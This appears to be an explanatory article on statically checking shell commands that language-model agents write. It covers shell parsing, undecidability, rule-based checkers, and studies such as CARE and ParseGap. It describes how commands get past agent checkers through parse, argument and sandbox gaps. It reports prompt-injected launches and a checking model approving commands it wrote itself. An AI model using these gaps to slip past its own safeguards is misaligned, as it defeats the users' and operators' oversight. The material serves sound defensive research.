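# Static checking of commands written by language model agents

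## How an agent's command is written, checked and run

Static checking of agent commands means examining a shell command or database query that a language model has written, before anything runs it. In program analysis, "static" describes any method that reads a program's text without executing it. The subject draws on two older lines of work. System administrators have long wanted tools that catch a destructive shell script before it runs, and web developers have had to prevent text typed by strangers from being run as database commands. Language models now write both shell and database commands, often without human supervision.

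An agent is a language model that can call tools. One common tool is a shell, which takes a line of text such as `ls notes` and starts the programs it names. Another is a database that accepts queries in SQL, the standard query language. While it works, an agent reads web pages, project files and error logs. Strangers may have written any of these, and the text can steer what the agent writes next. Many agent products therefore put a checker between the model and the tool. The checker is a program that reads each command before it runs and allows it, denies it or escalates it to a human for a decision.

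### From a README to a command string

Suppose that a user named Ana asks an agent how long her notes are. The agent opens the README, the introductory text file of her project, which a colleague wrote. It contains the sentence "Our counting options are in the variable FLAGS." The agent then proposes this command:

`wc $FLAGS ~/notes/*.txt 'to do' > total.txt`

The program `wc` counts lines, words and characters. Nothing in this example is harmful, but the colleague has already influenced the command, because the agent would have had no reason to write `$FLAGS` without the README.

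A language model produces only text, so it issues a command by writing a tool call, a larger piece of text that contains the command. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono show a typical tool call for a weather service. It is a structured record with a field that marks it as a tool call, an identifier, the tool's name, and the inputs. For a shell tool, one of the inputs holds the command string, which is the text the agent submits for execution, before any shell has interpreted it. They argue that such records are unusually well suited to formal checking. In their view, human review will not keep up with the volume and nobody can yet rely on the model's own goals, but a developer can write down a property such as "the database tool never deletes data" and test the generated text against it.

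The program around the model unpacks the record. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for such programs, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". It also treats tool results, web content, project files and messages from other agents only as data until the permission layer has evaluated them. In Ana's case, the rule applies to both the README and the command string.

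*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that all eight coding agents it examined handle commands in the same way. A checker parses the command string and returns allow, ask or deny. On "allow", it passes the same raw string to a shell, which parses it again. The checker's answer therefore applies only to its own parse, which may differ from the shell's. Deployed checkers do misread commands, and researchers have measured how often. Joshi's catalogue includes the rule that a checker should approve only what it reads exactly as the shell does, and lists the rule as an open problem for Joshi's own software.

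### What the shell does with the string

An operating system starts a program with an argument vector, a list of separate words, so the shell has to turn Ana's string into such a list. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) sets out the steps and their order, and bash, dash and other common shells follow them more or less closely. In this example, `FLAGS` holds the text `-l -w`, Ana's home directory is `/home/ana`, its `notes` directory holds `a.txt` and `b.txt`, and the current directory holds a file named `to do`.

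The shell first splits the string into tokens, which are either words or operators. An unquoted blank ends a word, and characters such as `;`, `|` and `>` begin an operator. Quoting suspends these rules. Single quotes make every character between them literal. Double quotes do the same except for the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash, which keep some or all of their special meaning. A backslash makes the next character literal. The shell makes no substitutions during this step and leaves the quote marks in the token.

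The shell then parses the tokens, grouping them into simple commands (a program name with its arguments, plus any variable assignments and redirections) and compound commands such as loops and conditionals. This produces a syntax tree, which represents the command's nested structure. Ana's tree contains one simple command with four words and one redirection.

Then the shell rewrites the words, a process called word expansion. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, count four stages with seven components. Four of the components belong to the opening stage, which runs through each word from beginning to end:

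- Tilde expansion replaces `~` with a home directory.
- Parameter expansion replaces `$FLAGS` with the variable's value.
- Command substitution, written `$(...)`, runs the enclosed command and puts its output in the word.
- Arithmetic expansion computes a number.

Ana's command uses only tilde and parameter expansion, but a checker should also look for command substitution, because it starts programs before the shell has finished expanding the outer command.

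The shell then performs field splitting, which cuts the text from an unquoted expansion into words, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines. The value `-l -w` becomes two words. The shell doesn't split `'to do'`, because the agent wrote that text directly and inside quotes. If the agent had quoted the variable as `"$FLAGS"`, `wc` would have received `-l -w` as a single option and probably failed.

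In pathname expansion, the shell replaces a wildcard pattern such as `/home/ana/notes/*.txt` with the matching paths on disk. Quote removal comes last and deletes only the quote marks that were in the original word. Quote marks that came from a variable's value remain as ordinary characters and don't prevent word splitting or pathname expansion.

After processing the command's words, the shell performs redirections. For `> total.txt`, it creates the file, or empties it if it already exists, before `wc` starts. An optional setting makes the shell refuse to empty an existing file. The redirection does not appear in the argument vector, so a checker that looks only at the program and its arguments would classify Ana's command as read-only, although it can destroy the old contents of `total.txt`.

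Finally, the shell looks for `wc`. Because the name has no slash, the shell first checks for a built-in command or a previously defined function with that name. If it finds neither, it searches the directories in the variable `PATH` and starts the program it finds there.

| Stage | The command afterwards |
|---|---|
| Tokens | `wc`, `$FLAGS`, `~/notes/*.txt`, `'to do'`, `>`, `total.txt` |
| Parsing | one simple command: four words, and a redirection to `total.txt` |
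| Tilde and parameter expansion | `wc`, `-l -w`, `/home/ana/notes/*.txt`, `'to do'` |
| Field splitting | `wc`, `-l`, `-w`, `/home/ana/notes/*.txt`, `'to do'` |
| Pathname expansion | `wc`, `-l`, `-w`, `/home/ana/notes/a.txt`, `/home/ana/notes/b.txt`, `'to do'` |
| Quote removal | the same six words, the last now `to do` |
| Redirection | the shell has opened `total.txt` and will send the output there |
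| Start | the program found for `wc` receives the six words as its argument vector |

Four words in the string became six in the argument vector, and the string alone does not determine which six, because they depend on a variable, the home directory and which files exist. When the input has several lines, an earlier line can also change how the shell reads a later one, because under the standard, the shell executes each complete command before it tokenizes and parses the next.

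### Judging one string and judging a template

Eff(*s*, *σ*) is the set of effects that the command string *s* has when a shell runs it in the state *σ*, which includes files, variables and installed programs. *F* is the set of effects that a policy forbids, such as deleting a protected file or starting an unlisted program. A checker that receives Ana's finished command has to determine whether Eff(*s*, *σ*) contains any effect in *F*. It has only the string and partial information about *σ* to work from, and usually a fraction of a second to decide.

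A developer who gives an agent a narrower tool has a different problem. Say the tool counts the lines of one file, and the agent supplies only the file's name *x*. The command is then a template, a command with fixed text and one or more unknown parts, here `wc -l 'x'`. The developer wants to know whether the behaviour is acceptable for every *x* in some set *V* of possible values:

for all *x* in *V*: Eff(*t*(*x*), *σ*) ∩ *F* = ∅

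where *t*(*x*) is the template with *x* filled in. Since *V* is normally infinite, testing can turn up a bad value but can never show that none exists. That takes a proof. In return, the developer does the work once, and at run time a checker needs only to confirm that the value lies in *V*. The approach has nothing to offer where the agent writes the whole command freely, because such a template has no fixed text to reason about.

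### Sound checks, false allows and false alarms

A false allow is a command with forbidden behaviour that the checker lets through. A false alarm is a harmless command that the checker denies or escalates. A sound check never makes a false allow, under stated assumptions. That is, for every string *s* that it allows and every state *σ* that the assumptions admit, Eff(*s*, *σ*) contains nothing from *F*. This guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions, which may include that the shell is a particular version of bash, that nobody has redefined `wc`, or that no other process changes the files between the check and the run.

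A checker that denies every command is sound, so a claim of soundness means little without the rate of false alarms on ordinary work. Escalation passes the decision, and the risk of error, to a human. An escalated command does not count as a false allow by the checker, even though a tired human may still approve a harmful one.

A static checker tests whether a command matches a forbidden pattern, which is a set of command strings or syntax trees that stands in for the forbidden behaviour. It cannot compare the behaviour itself with the policy because the command has not run yet. If the pattern contains every string that could behave badly, allowing only strings outside it is sound, but any harmless strings inside it cause false alarms. A good fit is hard to get for two reasons. The same behaviour can be written in endlessly many ways. For example, `wc`, `'wc'` and `w"c"` all name the same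 program once the shell has removed the quotes. A single string can also behave in many ways if it contains a variable such as `$FLAGS`, because its effect depends on the variable's value.

Both kinds of error appear in tests based on a well-known accident. In 2015 an updater for Valve's Steam game platform deleted everything its user could write to, because a variable that should have held a directory was empty. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, ran the current version of ShellCheck, the most widely used checker of shell style and errors, on variants of that script. ShellCheck, which works by matching syntax, missed a slightly different script with the same bug, and it still warned about a repaired script that tests for the empty value before deleting anything. ShellCheck only prints advice, but a gate built on the same kind of pattern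 would have allowed the dangerous script and blocked the safe one.

### Why no algorithm can settle every case

No checker can avoid both false allows and false alarms for arbitrary shell programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what a program computes, and only some programs have it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has the property. The same reasoning applies to shell programs because the shell's loops, variables and arithmetic are enough to express any computation.

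No algorithm can correctly determine, for every shell script, whether the script deletes a protected file. For any program *M* that computes something without touching files, a script can run *M* and then delete the protected file. This script deletes the file exactly when *M* finishes. If an algorithm *D* could always tell whether a script deletes the file, it would therefore reveal whether *M* ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every such program.

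Agents mostly write short commands without loops, which is why checking works at all in practice. But a short command can start a long program. For example, `make` runs whatever instructions the project's build file contains. A time limit helps in theory, since one could copy the entire machine, run the command in the copy until the limit, and look at the result. That is no longer a static check, though, and the copy cannot include the responses a remote server will give.

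A checker can deal with commands that are hard to analyse in three ways, and practical systems combine them. It can restrict the language and accept only commands simple enough to analyse completely, for example those without substitutions or loops. It can approximate, by computing a set of effects that is certain to include the real ones and accepting some false alarms. Or it can escalate whatever it fails to understand. In *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts*, Treinen calls the automatic verification of all installation scripts in the Debian Linux distribution "an impossible task", partly because of the richness of the shell's execution model.

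An approximate analysis can also miss some problems by design. Lazarek and colleagues observe that almost any script does something dangerous in some sufficiently strange environment, so a tool that considered every environment would flag nearly everything. Their analysis assumes that commands succeed unless the script itself branches on failure. This keeps false alarms down but misses bugs that only appear in unusual conditions. That is sensible for a tool that looks for programmers' mistakes, but less so for a gate, because an attacker may be able to arrange the unusual conditions.

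### Finite automata and regular languages

Many checks are based on the finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. A fixed table gives the next state for each current state and character. The automaton accepts the string if it is in a state marked as accepting after reading the last character. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

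In a simplified shell where single quotes are the only form of quoting, for example, a checker might accept only strings in which every quote is closed and every semicolon, the character that separates two commands, is inside quotes. An automaton with three states can do this. It starts in "outside", which is also the only accepting state.

| Current state | Reads `'` | Reads `;` | Reads anything else |
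|---|---|---|---|
| outside | inside | trap | outside |
| inside | outside | inside | inside |
| trap | trap | trap | trap |

On `echo 'a;b'`, the automaton stays in the outside state through `echo` and the blank, moves to the inside state at the opening quote, stays there through `a;b`, returns to the outside state at the closing quote and accepts. On `echo a;b`, it enters the trap state at the semicolon and stays there. Double quotes and backslashes can be handled the same way with a few more states.

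Regular languages are useful here because a program can combine and search their automata to settle some questions about templates. Given automata for two languages, it can build one for the strings in both, in either, or outside one of them. It can also decide whether an automaton accepts any string by searching for a path from the start to an accepting state. For example, consider the template `echo 'x'`, where *x* may be any text without a single quote. The strings that this template yields form a regular language *T*, and the strings that the three-state automaton rejects form another, *P*, which serves as the forbidden pattern. To find out whether the two overlap, the program runs both automata side by side, with pairs of states as the new states, and searches for a reachable pair in which both accept. With *m* and *n* states there are at most *m* × *n* pairs, so the search ends. Here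 it finds no such pair, which shows that none of the infinitely many values of *x* produces a forbidden string. If *x* may contain single quotes, the search does find such a pair, and the path to it gives a value that breaks the template. String solvers, which find values satisfying a formula about unknown strings or show that none exist, extend this method to operations such as replacement.

In the real shell, a token that contains `$(` runs to the matching closing parenthesis, and substitutions may nest to any depth. Finding that parenthesis requires counting without limit, which a finite automaton cannot do. An automaton with *n* states that reads *n* opening marks in a row must pass through some state twice. After that it cannot tell two different depths apart, so it will accept a string with the wrong number of closing marks or reject a correct one. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod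 and Treinen, 2018) states the general result that regular expressions, the usual notation for regular languages, cannot specify how the shell recognises tokens. A checker built on regular expressions alone has to treat nested constructs as unreadable or get some of them wrong.

### Formal accounts of the shell

In response, Régis-Gianas and colleagues built Morbig, a parser that reads a script without running it and produces a syntax tree that follows the POSIX grammar. Nesting is not the only difficulty, because the shell's designers never intended its language to be parsed statically. How the shell splits a line into tokens depends on the grammatical context, the published grammar is ambiguous, and the shell alternates between reading commands and executing them.

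Aliases, the extreme case, are user-defined abbreviations whose text the shell processes as if it had stood in the input. If an earlier command defines an alias only when some long computation gives a certain answer, the structure of the next line depends on that answer. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, therefore call parsing undecidable for scripts that use `alias`, so Rice's obstacle already arises in parsing, before any analysis of what a command does. Morbig avoids the problem by handling only some alias definitions. According to its Debian manual page, *morbig(1)*, it carries out those at the top level of a script but not those inside conditionals and other control structures. Its makers claim that it covers "a well-defined and realistic subset" of the language. The problem seems to be narrow in practice. Oils (2019), the project that develops the bash-compatible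 shell OSH, also describes parsing bash as undecidable but maintains that almost all of the language can be parsed statically.

The Morbig parser was intended for CoLiS, a French research project on Debian's maintainer scripts. These are small shell programs that run with full administrator rights whenever a user installs, updates or removes a package. Testing misses some of their faults. Régis-Gianas and Treinen give the example of a mail package that entered Debian's development version in January 2018 and was found in March to be impossible to uninstall, because its removal script tried to delete a directory as if it were a file. In *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen used Morbig to analyse all 31,521 scripts in their corpus. In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) then combined symbolic execution,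 which runs a program on symbols that each stand for many possible values, with logical constraints on the shape of the file system. They found over 150 violations of Debian's policy that led to bug reports.

CoLiS translates each script into a much smaller, precisely defined language before analysing it, so it cannot handle shell features that have no translation. Greenberg and Blatt instead formally defined the whole POSIX shell in Smoosh, which is also a working shell. In Smoosh, one function performs a single step of expansion and another performs a single step of command evaluation. Each can call the other, because a word may contain a command and a command contains words. Smoosh interacts with the operating system only through an interface of 40 operations. One version of the interface makes real system calls, and another simulates them so that a user can see step by step how a command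 would be evaluated without running it.

The evidence for Smoosh's accuracy comes from tests. Greenberg and Blatt used 418 of the 494 shell tests in the official POSIX suite, leaving out one that is not in use, those that need checking by hand and those that depend on locale (the settings for language and region). Smoosh failed none of the 418, while bash 4.4 failed 4, dash 20 and mksh 35. Smoosh also failed none of a further 161 tests that Greenberg and Blatt wrote themselves, but this is weaker evidence because they developed the tests and the shell together. The CoLiS interpreter passed only 8 of those 161, mostly because it lacked features such as assignments within commands and the `break` statement. This result reflects how small the CoLiS language was in 2019, but it is a poor guide to the share of real scripts the project could handle, because many of the tests cover obscure behaviour.

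Smoosh uses the parser from dash, which lacks common bash extensions such as the `[[` test and mishandles characters longer than one byte. Smoosh also does not implement locales. Its simulated mode follows only one path through a program, does not store file contents and cannot run external programs. It could trace the words of Ana's command as far as quote removal, but it could not simulate the redirection to `total.txt`. No definition of the shell covers what `wc` does with its six words.

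The standard also leaves some behaviour open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in the 2018 edition. For example, shells differ when a loop calls a function that contains `break`. Most ignore the `break` and run the rest of the function, but zsh and an old version of bash leave the loop immediately. Smoosh ignores the `break` by default. A proof about commands that relies on Smoosh's definition therefore holds for the bash on an agent's machine only where the two shells behave the same way.

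## Rules that match the text or the syntax tree

Most checkers in use today compare a command with rules that a developer or user wrote in advance. They differ mainly in how much of the command's structure they work out before applying the rules. Ana's command from the previous section, `wc $FLAGS ~/notes/*.txt 'to do' > total.txt`, shows the difference.

| Kind of rule | What the checker reads | What it finds in Ana's command | What it misses |
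|---|---|---|---|
| Substring or regular expression | the characters of the string | whether certain characters occur, and in what order | which characters are a program name, an argument or quoted text |
| Command prefix | the leading words of each simple command | `wc` | the remaining arguments, and often the redirection |
| Syntax tree | program names, arguments, redirections and substitutions | `wc`, three arguments (one an unexpanded variable), output to `total.txt` | the value of `FLAGS`, the files on disk, and what `wc` does with its arguments |

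### Rules over raw text

The simplest rule searches the command string for certain characters. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that uses such rules when diagnosing and repairing office computers. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for evaluating written policies, checks every command that would change the computer and assigns it to one of three tiers. Commands in the allow tier run at once, those in the warn tier run only after the user has read an explanation and agreed, and those in the deny tier never run. One deny rule converts the command to lower case and blocks it if it contains the words `netsh`, `firewall` and `delete`, a combination that normally deletes a firewall rule on Windows.

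A rule that matches text tests only whether certain words occur in a command. A command that prints the sentence "never delete a netsh firewall rule" would match, although it changes nothing. The lack of a match is also weak evidence that a command is safe, because a shell accepts many spellings of the same word. In a ten-week pilot on 100 Windows machines, Ahuja and colleagues measured diagnosis time, answer quality and user satisfaction, but not how often the policy misjudged a command.

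A regular expression can also specify order and position, for example that one word must follow another. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such rules for destructive commands and data theft as a baseline for a more elaborate checker. The rules caught only 38 of 220 dangerous commands but raised no false alarms on 329 harmless ones. On a separate collection of published exploit scripts, the same rules did better overall than every other method tested, including several that used language models. Exploit scripts tend to repeat a few stock phrases, which text rules catch easily. A text rule's detection rate therefore depends heavily on who wrote the commands.

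### Command prefixes

A prefix rule allows a command whose leading words match an entry such as `git status`. To compare whole words, the checker first splits the command string roughly as the shell would. Git, a tool for recording versions of a project, has some subcommands that only display information and others that change files or contact a server. A two-word entry can permit one subcommand without permitting the rest. Since `;`, `&&` and `|` can join several commands on a line, the checker also has to find where each one begins. Otherwise it would allow the whole line whenever the first command matched.

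A prefix rule ignores everything after the matching words. This is convenient because one entry for `wc` covers every file that Ana might want to count, but it also covers every option that the program accepts. That hardly matters for `wc`, which has no option that writes a file. Some other programs that people mostly use to display text have options that write files or start another program, and a prefix rule gives the same answer whether or not a command includes those options.

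### Syntax trees

A checker that builds a syntax tree can find every simple command in a line, with its arguments and redirections, even inside loops and command substitutions, so its rules can be more exact. One rule might permit `wc` only when the output goes to the screen, which would stop Ana's command from emptying `total.txt`. Another might require the program name to be fixed text rather than a variable.

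The tree describes the command before word expansion, so it contains `$FLAGS` rather than its value, such as `-l -w`. Rule authors must decide in advance whether to allow such unexpanded words, which risks a false allow, or refuse them, which causes false alarms on ordinary scripts. The rules also work only if the parser divides the line into the same commands as the shell does.

Six of the eight coding agents that Li examined build a syntax tree, and five of those use tree-sitter, an open-source parser toolkit. The other two split the command string into tokens or match it with regular expressions. Several of the six then apply prefix or wildcard rules to the commands in the tree, so one product often combines different kinds of rule.

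### Forbidden commands or permitted commands

Any of these rules can belong to a denylist, which names forbidden commands, or to an allowlist, which names permitted ones. Omitting a dangerous command from a denylist produces a false allow, while omitting a safe command from an allowlist produces a false alarm, which a human can correct by approving the command. This difference matters more as people install software, because a denylist permits each new program until someone adds it.

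Writing a complete denylist for, say, file deletion requires knowing every program on the machine that can delete a file. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 denylists from public projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that aim to block a given kind of file operation, depending on the kind, miss at least one command that performs it.

Whoever writes an allowlist needs to know only whether each listed program can do harm, and can usually find out from the program's manual. But an allowlist is sound only if every command that matches an entry is harmless. An entry that consists of just a program's name allows that program to run with any options, and many common programs have options that can do harm.

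### Refusing what the parser cannot read

A checker needs a rule for commands that its parser cannot handle. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, describes a checker that refuses them. It protects large shared computers, where a scheduler assigns the jobs that users submit to machines. A single launch command can commit thousands of hours of machine time, and it runs with the user's full rights.

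The checker receives the command string, the working directory, the agent's identity and any variables that the tool call sets. It splits the string into simple commands and strips wrappers such as `nice` and `timeout`, which only change how another program runs. If a command passes text or a script to another shell, the checker reads that too, down to a fixed depth. It then converts each launch into a record of the programs to start, the number of processes and machines, the time limit, the queue and the account to charge. It compares this record with the site's policy, which can list permitted programs and queues (an empty list permits nothing, but a missing list imposes no limit), cap the size and duration of a job, and set a total budget.

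The checker refuses a launch if an argument contains a variable it cannot resolve, if it does not recognize the spelling of an option, or if a quote never closes. It would therefore refuse a launch with an argument like Ana's `$FLAGS`, even if the variable held a harmless value. It also refuses any command that changes the variables that determine which programs and libraries the system loads. Metere decided against using a second language model to judge doubtful cases. An auditor could not reproduce that model's decision from the policy and the command text, and an attacker who can manipulate an agent into attempting a launch might also manipulate the second model into approving it.

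A checker that refuses text it cannot read can still misread other text. Metere reports two such defects, both since repaired. The checker counted 2 processes in a request for 64. It could also examine a different script from the one the scheduler ran if an earlier command on the line changed the directory.

In the main test with a language model, sixteen agents attempted 24 launches ordered by planted instructions, and the checker denied them all. It allowed all 108 legitimate launches. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 24 attempts were independent, a checker that missed about one such launch in nine would have around a 6% chance of stopping them all. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system, and the test used scripted prompts. Launch commands probably suit a strict parser better than general shell work does, because they follow a few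 fixed forms. The checker leaves all other commands to a separate gate. It also does not examine a permitted program's input files or parameters, so an agent can still launch an approved simulation with the wrong data.

### Adding up partial evidence

Liu and colleagues' checker, CARE, handles commands that no single rule settles. Its three stages are canonicalization, attribution and resolution, and only the last uses a language model.

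Canonicalization rewrites the command into a standard form without running anything. It removes wrappers, simplifies quoting, decodes some encoded text and undoes simple disguises. It makes only one pass and keeps the original words alongside the rewritten ones so that later steps can examine both.

Attribution then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- The structure score comes from the syntax tree and equals the severity of the worst feature in it, such as handing text to another shell.
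- The meaning score comes from a dictionary that assigns each program name to a risk class. Certain options, targets and combinations raise it.
- The path score depends on which files the command names and whether it reads or writes them. Reading a system file scores low and writing to it scores high, while any access to a file of secrets scores high.
- The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known attack idioms. Most are based on two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK (techniques that attackers use) and GTFOBins (ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse), and the researchers added 16 of their own.

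CARE combines the scores with fixed weights:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows the command if the total is below 0.15, denies it at 0.35 or above, and treats anything in between as unclear. Each kind of evidence adds at most 0.3, so no single kind is enough to deny a command. In one example, a command that starts a second shell scores 0.6 for meaning and 0 for everything else, so its total is 0.18 and it counts as unclear. When the parser fails, CARE denies the command only if it also contains high-risk words, which is a milder policy than Metere's.

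Resolution handles the unclear commands. It immediately denies any command with a single strong piece of evidence against it, such as a write to a protected location or a confident match with a catalogue rule. It sends the rest, with the scores, to a language model, which returns allow or deny and defaults to deny when uncertain.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. The dangerous ones came from two public attack collections, plus 12 that the researchers added. Most of the harmless ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with English descriptions. The researchers tuned the weights and thresholds on 1,313 other commands and kept commands built from the same template on one side of the split. The comparison covered twelve configurations, including no checker at all and two versions of CARE. Six of them show the range:

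| Checker | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (rules in four layers) | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| General language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.2% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety classifier) | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without the language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
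| CARE with the language model | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

The comparison somewhat favours CARE, because Granite Guardian was not designed for shell commands and OpenClaw4Layer is the researchers' own re-implementation of a published design. CARE's language model received only 23 of the 549 commands. It allowed three harmless file transfers that would otherwise have been blocked, too few to be statistically significant. The model could not have raised the detection rate, because CARE without it blocks every unclear command.

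The threshold matters much more. When Liu and colleagues lowered the allow threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, the version without the language model caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands but also blocked 23.1% of the harmless ones. They also removed one kind of evidence at a time. Removing the dictionary of program names lowered detection from 75.9% to 42.3%, and removing the path score lowered it to 52.7%. Removing the syntax tree and its structure score lowered it only to 73.2%, possibly because the test set was not designed to exploit parsing errors.

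CARE did less well on unfamiliar commands. On three further collections (misused Unix programs, disguised commands and exploit scripts), the full version blocked 8.1% to 13.0% of the harmless commands, about ten times its rate on the main test. These collections are a harder test, since some of their harmless commands contain words that look dangerous.

Another test used 600 commands that a language model wrote in response to attack instructions. Without a checker, 74.8% of them ran successfully in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch. CARE reduced that to 37.3% without its language model but only to 52.5% with it, because the model allowed commands that the static stages had marked as unclear. Liu and colleagues suspect the model did this because it had written the commands itself. Nobody has yet repeated the test with two different models, so the cause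 remains uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to assume that adding a language model makes a checker safer.

CARE is not a sound check, and its makers describe it as partial risk reduction. In their example, 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24, and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its denials would be false alarms, even though it would block fewer than 1% of harmless commands.

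### Comparing eight checkers with bash

The CARE tests mostly label a command as dangerous based on the collection it came from. In ParseGap, Li instead ran each command and recorded its effects. ParseGap is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and Li also proposes a rival design, ShellPlan, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

ParseGap gives each command string to a product's unmodified checker and, separately, to bash 5.2 in an isolated container. It records which programs bash starts and which files change. The main policy permits 18 programs for inspecting files, read-only Git subcommands, and restricted uses of two further programs. It forbids all other programs and all lasting file changes. A command is active if it produces at least one forbidden effect when run in bash without a sandbox. A violation is an active command that the checker allows, which makes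 it a false allow observed in one machine state. The study doesn't count reading private files as a forbidden effect, so its results don't measure data leaks.

Li distinguishes three places where the checker's decision and the actual behaviour can diverge, and one violation can involve several of them.

Parse divergence occurs when the checker allows a command because it parses the command differently from bash, either in where the command ends or in which words it contains. In two products, for example, a defect in a shared parser merged a second command into the arguments of a harmless one. The checker never applied its rules to the second command, so even an explicit denylist entry could not block it.

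Utility divergence occurs when the checker identifies the same commands as bash, but a permitted program does something forbidden because of its arguments, a variable set on the same line, or a redirection. Ana's `> total.txt` would be an example if a checker allowed it under the read-only policy. All eight checkers had violations of this kind.

Confinement divergence occurs when the checker's answer changes the sandbox that a product puts around a command, and the command then has an effect that the user's setting would have prevented. In one product, matching an allow rule also switched off the sandbox. The read-only sandbox by itself prevented lasting file changes in all 55 test cases about program arguments, but 39 of those cases matched an allow rule and would have run without the sandbox.

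Across six test sets, Li collected 4,174 active cases. The share that each checker allowed varied enormously:

| Test set | Active cases | Lowest share allowed | Highest share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from past security advisories | 33 | 6.1% | 63.6% |
| Combinations of shell syntax | 405 | 1.5% | 55.8% |
| Attack templates | 968 | 0.9% | 45.9% |
| Automatic mutations | 2,685 | 3.6% | 48.7% |
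| Arguments of permitted programs | 55 | 16.4% | 85.5% |
| Changes to project files | 28 | 14.3% | 96.4% |

Most of the cases were designed to defeat checkers, so these rates are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how often agents run harmful commands in ordinary use. Five of the six checkers that build a syntax tree allowed between 1.5% and 4.0% of the syntax cases, while the two that rely on tokens or regular expressions allowed 44.0% and 55.8%. The sixth tree-based checker allowed 54.6%, but it has a separate fault: a user's allow rule can override a warning that the checker has already raised. Li attributes this checker's high rates on two of the other test sets to that fault.

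Better parsing helped much less with program arguments, where the six tree-based checkers still allowed 16.4% to 85.5% of the 55 cases. One product allowed 20 despite having 15 hand-written guards for particular programs. An early version of ShellPlan that lacked detailed rules for each program's arguments allowed 32. The remaining problem is therefore mostly missing knowledge of the programs, which a more accurate shell grammar does not supply.

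Li also ran the attack templates under a looser policy that combines a broad allowlist with a denylist. Two checkers gave the same results under both policies. For the other six, the share of cases allowed rose from a range of 0.9% to 45.9% under the read-only policy to a range of 7.2% to 87.0% under the looser one. The increase overstates the failures because the cases were chosen for breaking the read-only policy, and the looser policy permits some of their effects.

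To test whether the violations could occur in complete products, Li had two language models operate the agents and asked them directly to run the test commands. With restrictive rules switched on, 56 of 66 trials produced the forbidden effect. In most of the other 10, the model declined to issue the command, and the checkers stopped very few. The trials show that the violations can occur in complete products, but not how often text from a stranger would lead an agent to run such commands, because the prompts requested them outright.

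The checkers that allowed the fewest forbidden commands also escalated the most harmless ones. Li's test used 161 harmless read-only commands and 316 commands that were not read-only, which a checker enforcing the policy should not allow. The two checkers that escalated the most harmless commands, 17.4% and 23.0%, each allowed only 2 of the 316. Four others escalated fewer than 4% of the harmless commands but allowed between 12 and 53 of the 316. Another escalated 11.2% and still allowed 18, more than the 12 allowed by one of those four. The checker that escalated no harmless commands allowed 219, but the comparison is unfair to it because its built-in check did not match the test policy.

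## Separating the untrusted parts of a command from the rest

The rules in the previous section apply to a whole command, regardless of who influenced it. A checker could be more precise if it could distinguish the parts an outsider chose. This is often possible in ordinary software, because the programmer writes a fixed template, such as `wc -l 'x'`, and the program keeps track of the user's text that replaces *x*. The rest of the command comes from the programmer.

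A language model leaves no such gap, because it generates each piece of a command from all the text it has received, including the user's request and any files and web pages it has read. The README that led Ana's agent to write `$FLAGS` may also have made it more likely to save the result in `total.txt`. Nobody can tell from the string whether it did, so the only safe assumption is that a stranger whose text the agent has read may have influenced every character.

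### What a proof about a template is worth

Suppose a developer has proved that for every *x* without a single quote, the command `wc -l 'x'` makes the shell start one program, `wc`, with the two arguments `-l` and *x*. The developer's own program assembles the command and rejects any *x* that contains a single quote. A stranger who controls *x* can choose which file `wc` reads, or supply an option by starting *x* with a dash, but cannot add a redirection or a second command. Because the proof covers every allowed *x*, it also rules out attempts to do so that nobody has thought of yet.

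Now suppose an agent has a general shell tool and, influenced by something it has read, writes `wc -l 'a.txt' > total.txt`. The theorem is still true but does not apply to this command, because no permitted value of *x* turns the template into it. The outsider can now influence the whole command, so a proof would have to cover every possible command string, some of which delete protected files.

A checker could recover part of the guarantee by allowing a finished string only if it matches a template that someone has already proved safe. An outsider could still influence which template the agent uses, when it uses it, and what value it fills in.

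### Fixing the plan before reading

A prompt injection is text that diverts a model from its user's instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that limit the effects of such text. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers apply the designs to ten example applications, including an assistant that finds and moves files and an agent that answers questions from SQL databases. They assess the designs' drawbacks by argument rather than experiment.

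The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model only translates the user's request into one of several predefined commands or templates and never sees the output. A developer can examine each template in advance. For the file assistant, however, the design shifts most of the work to the developer and gives up the main benefit of using a language model, its ability to find files by what they are about.

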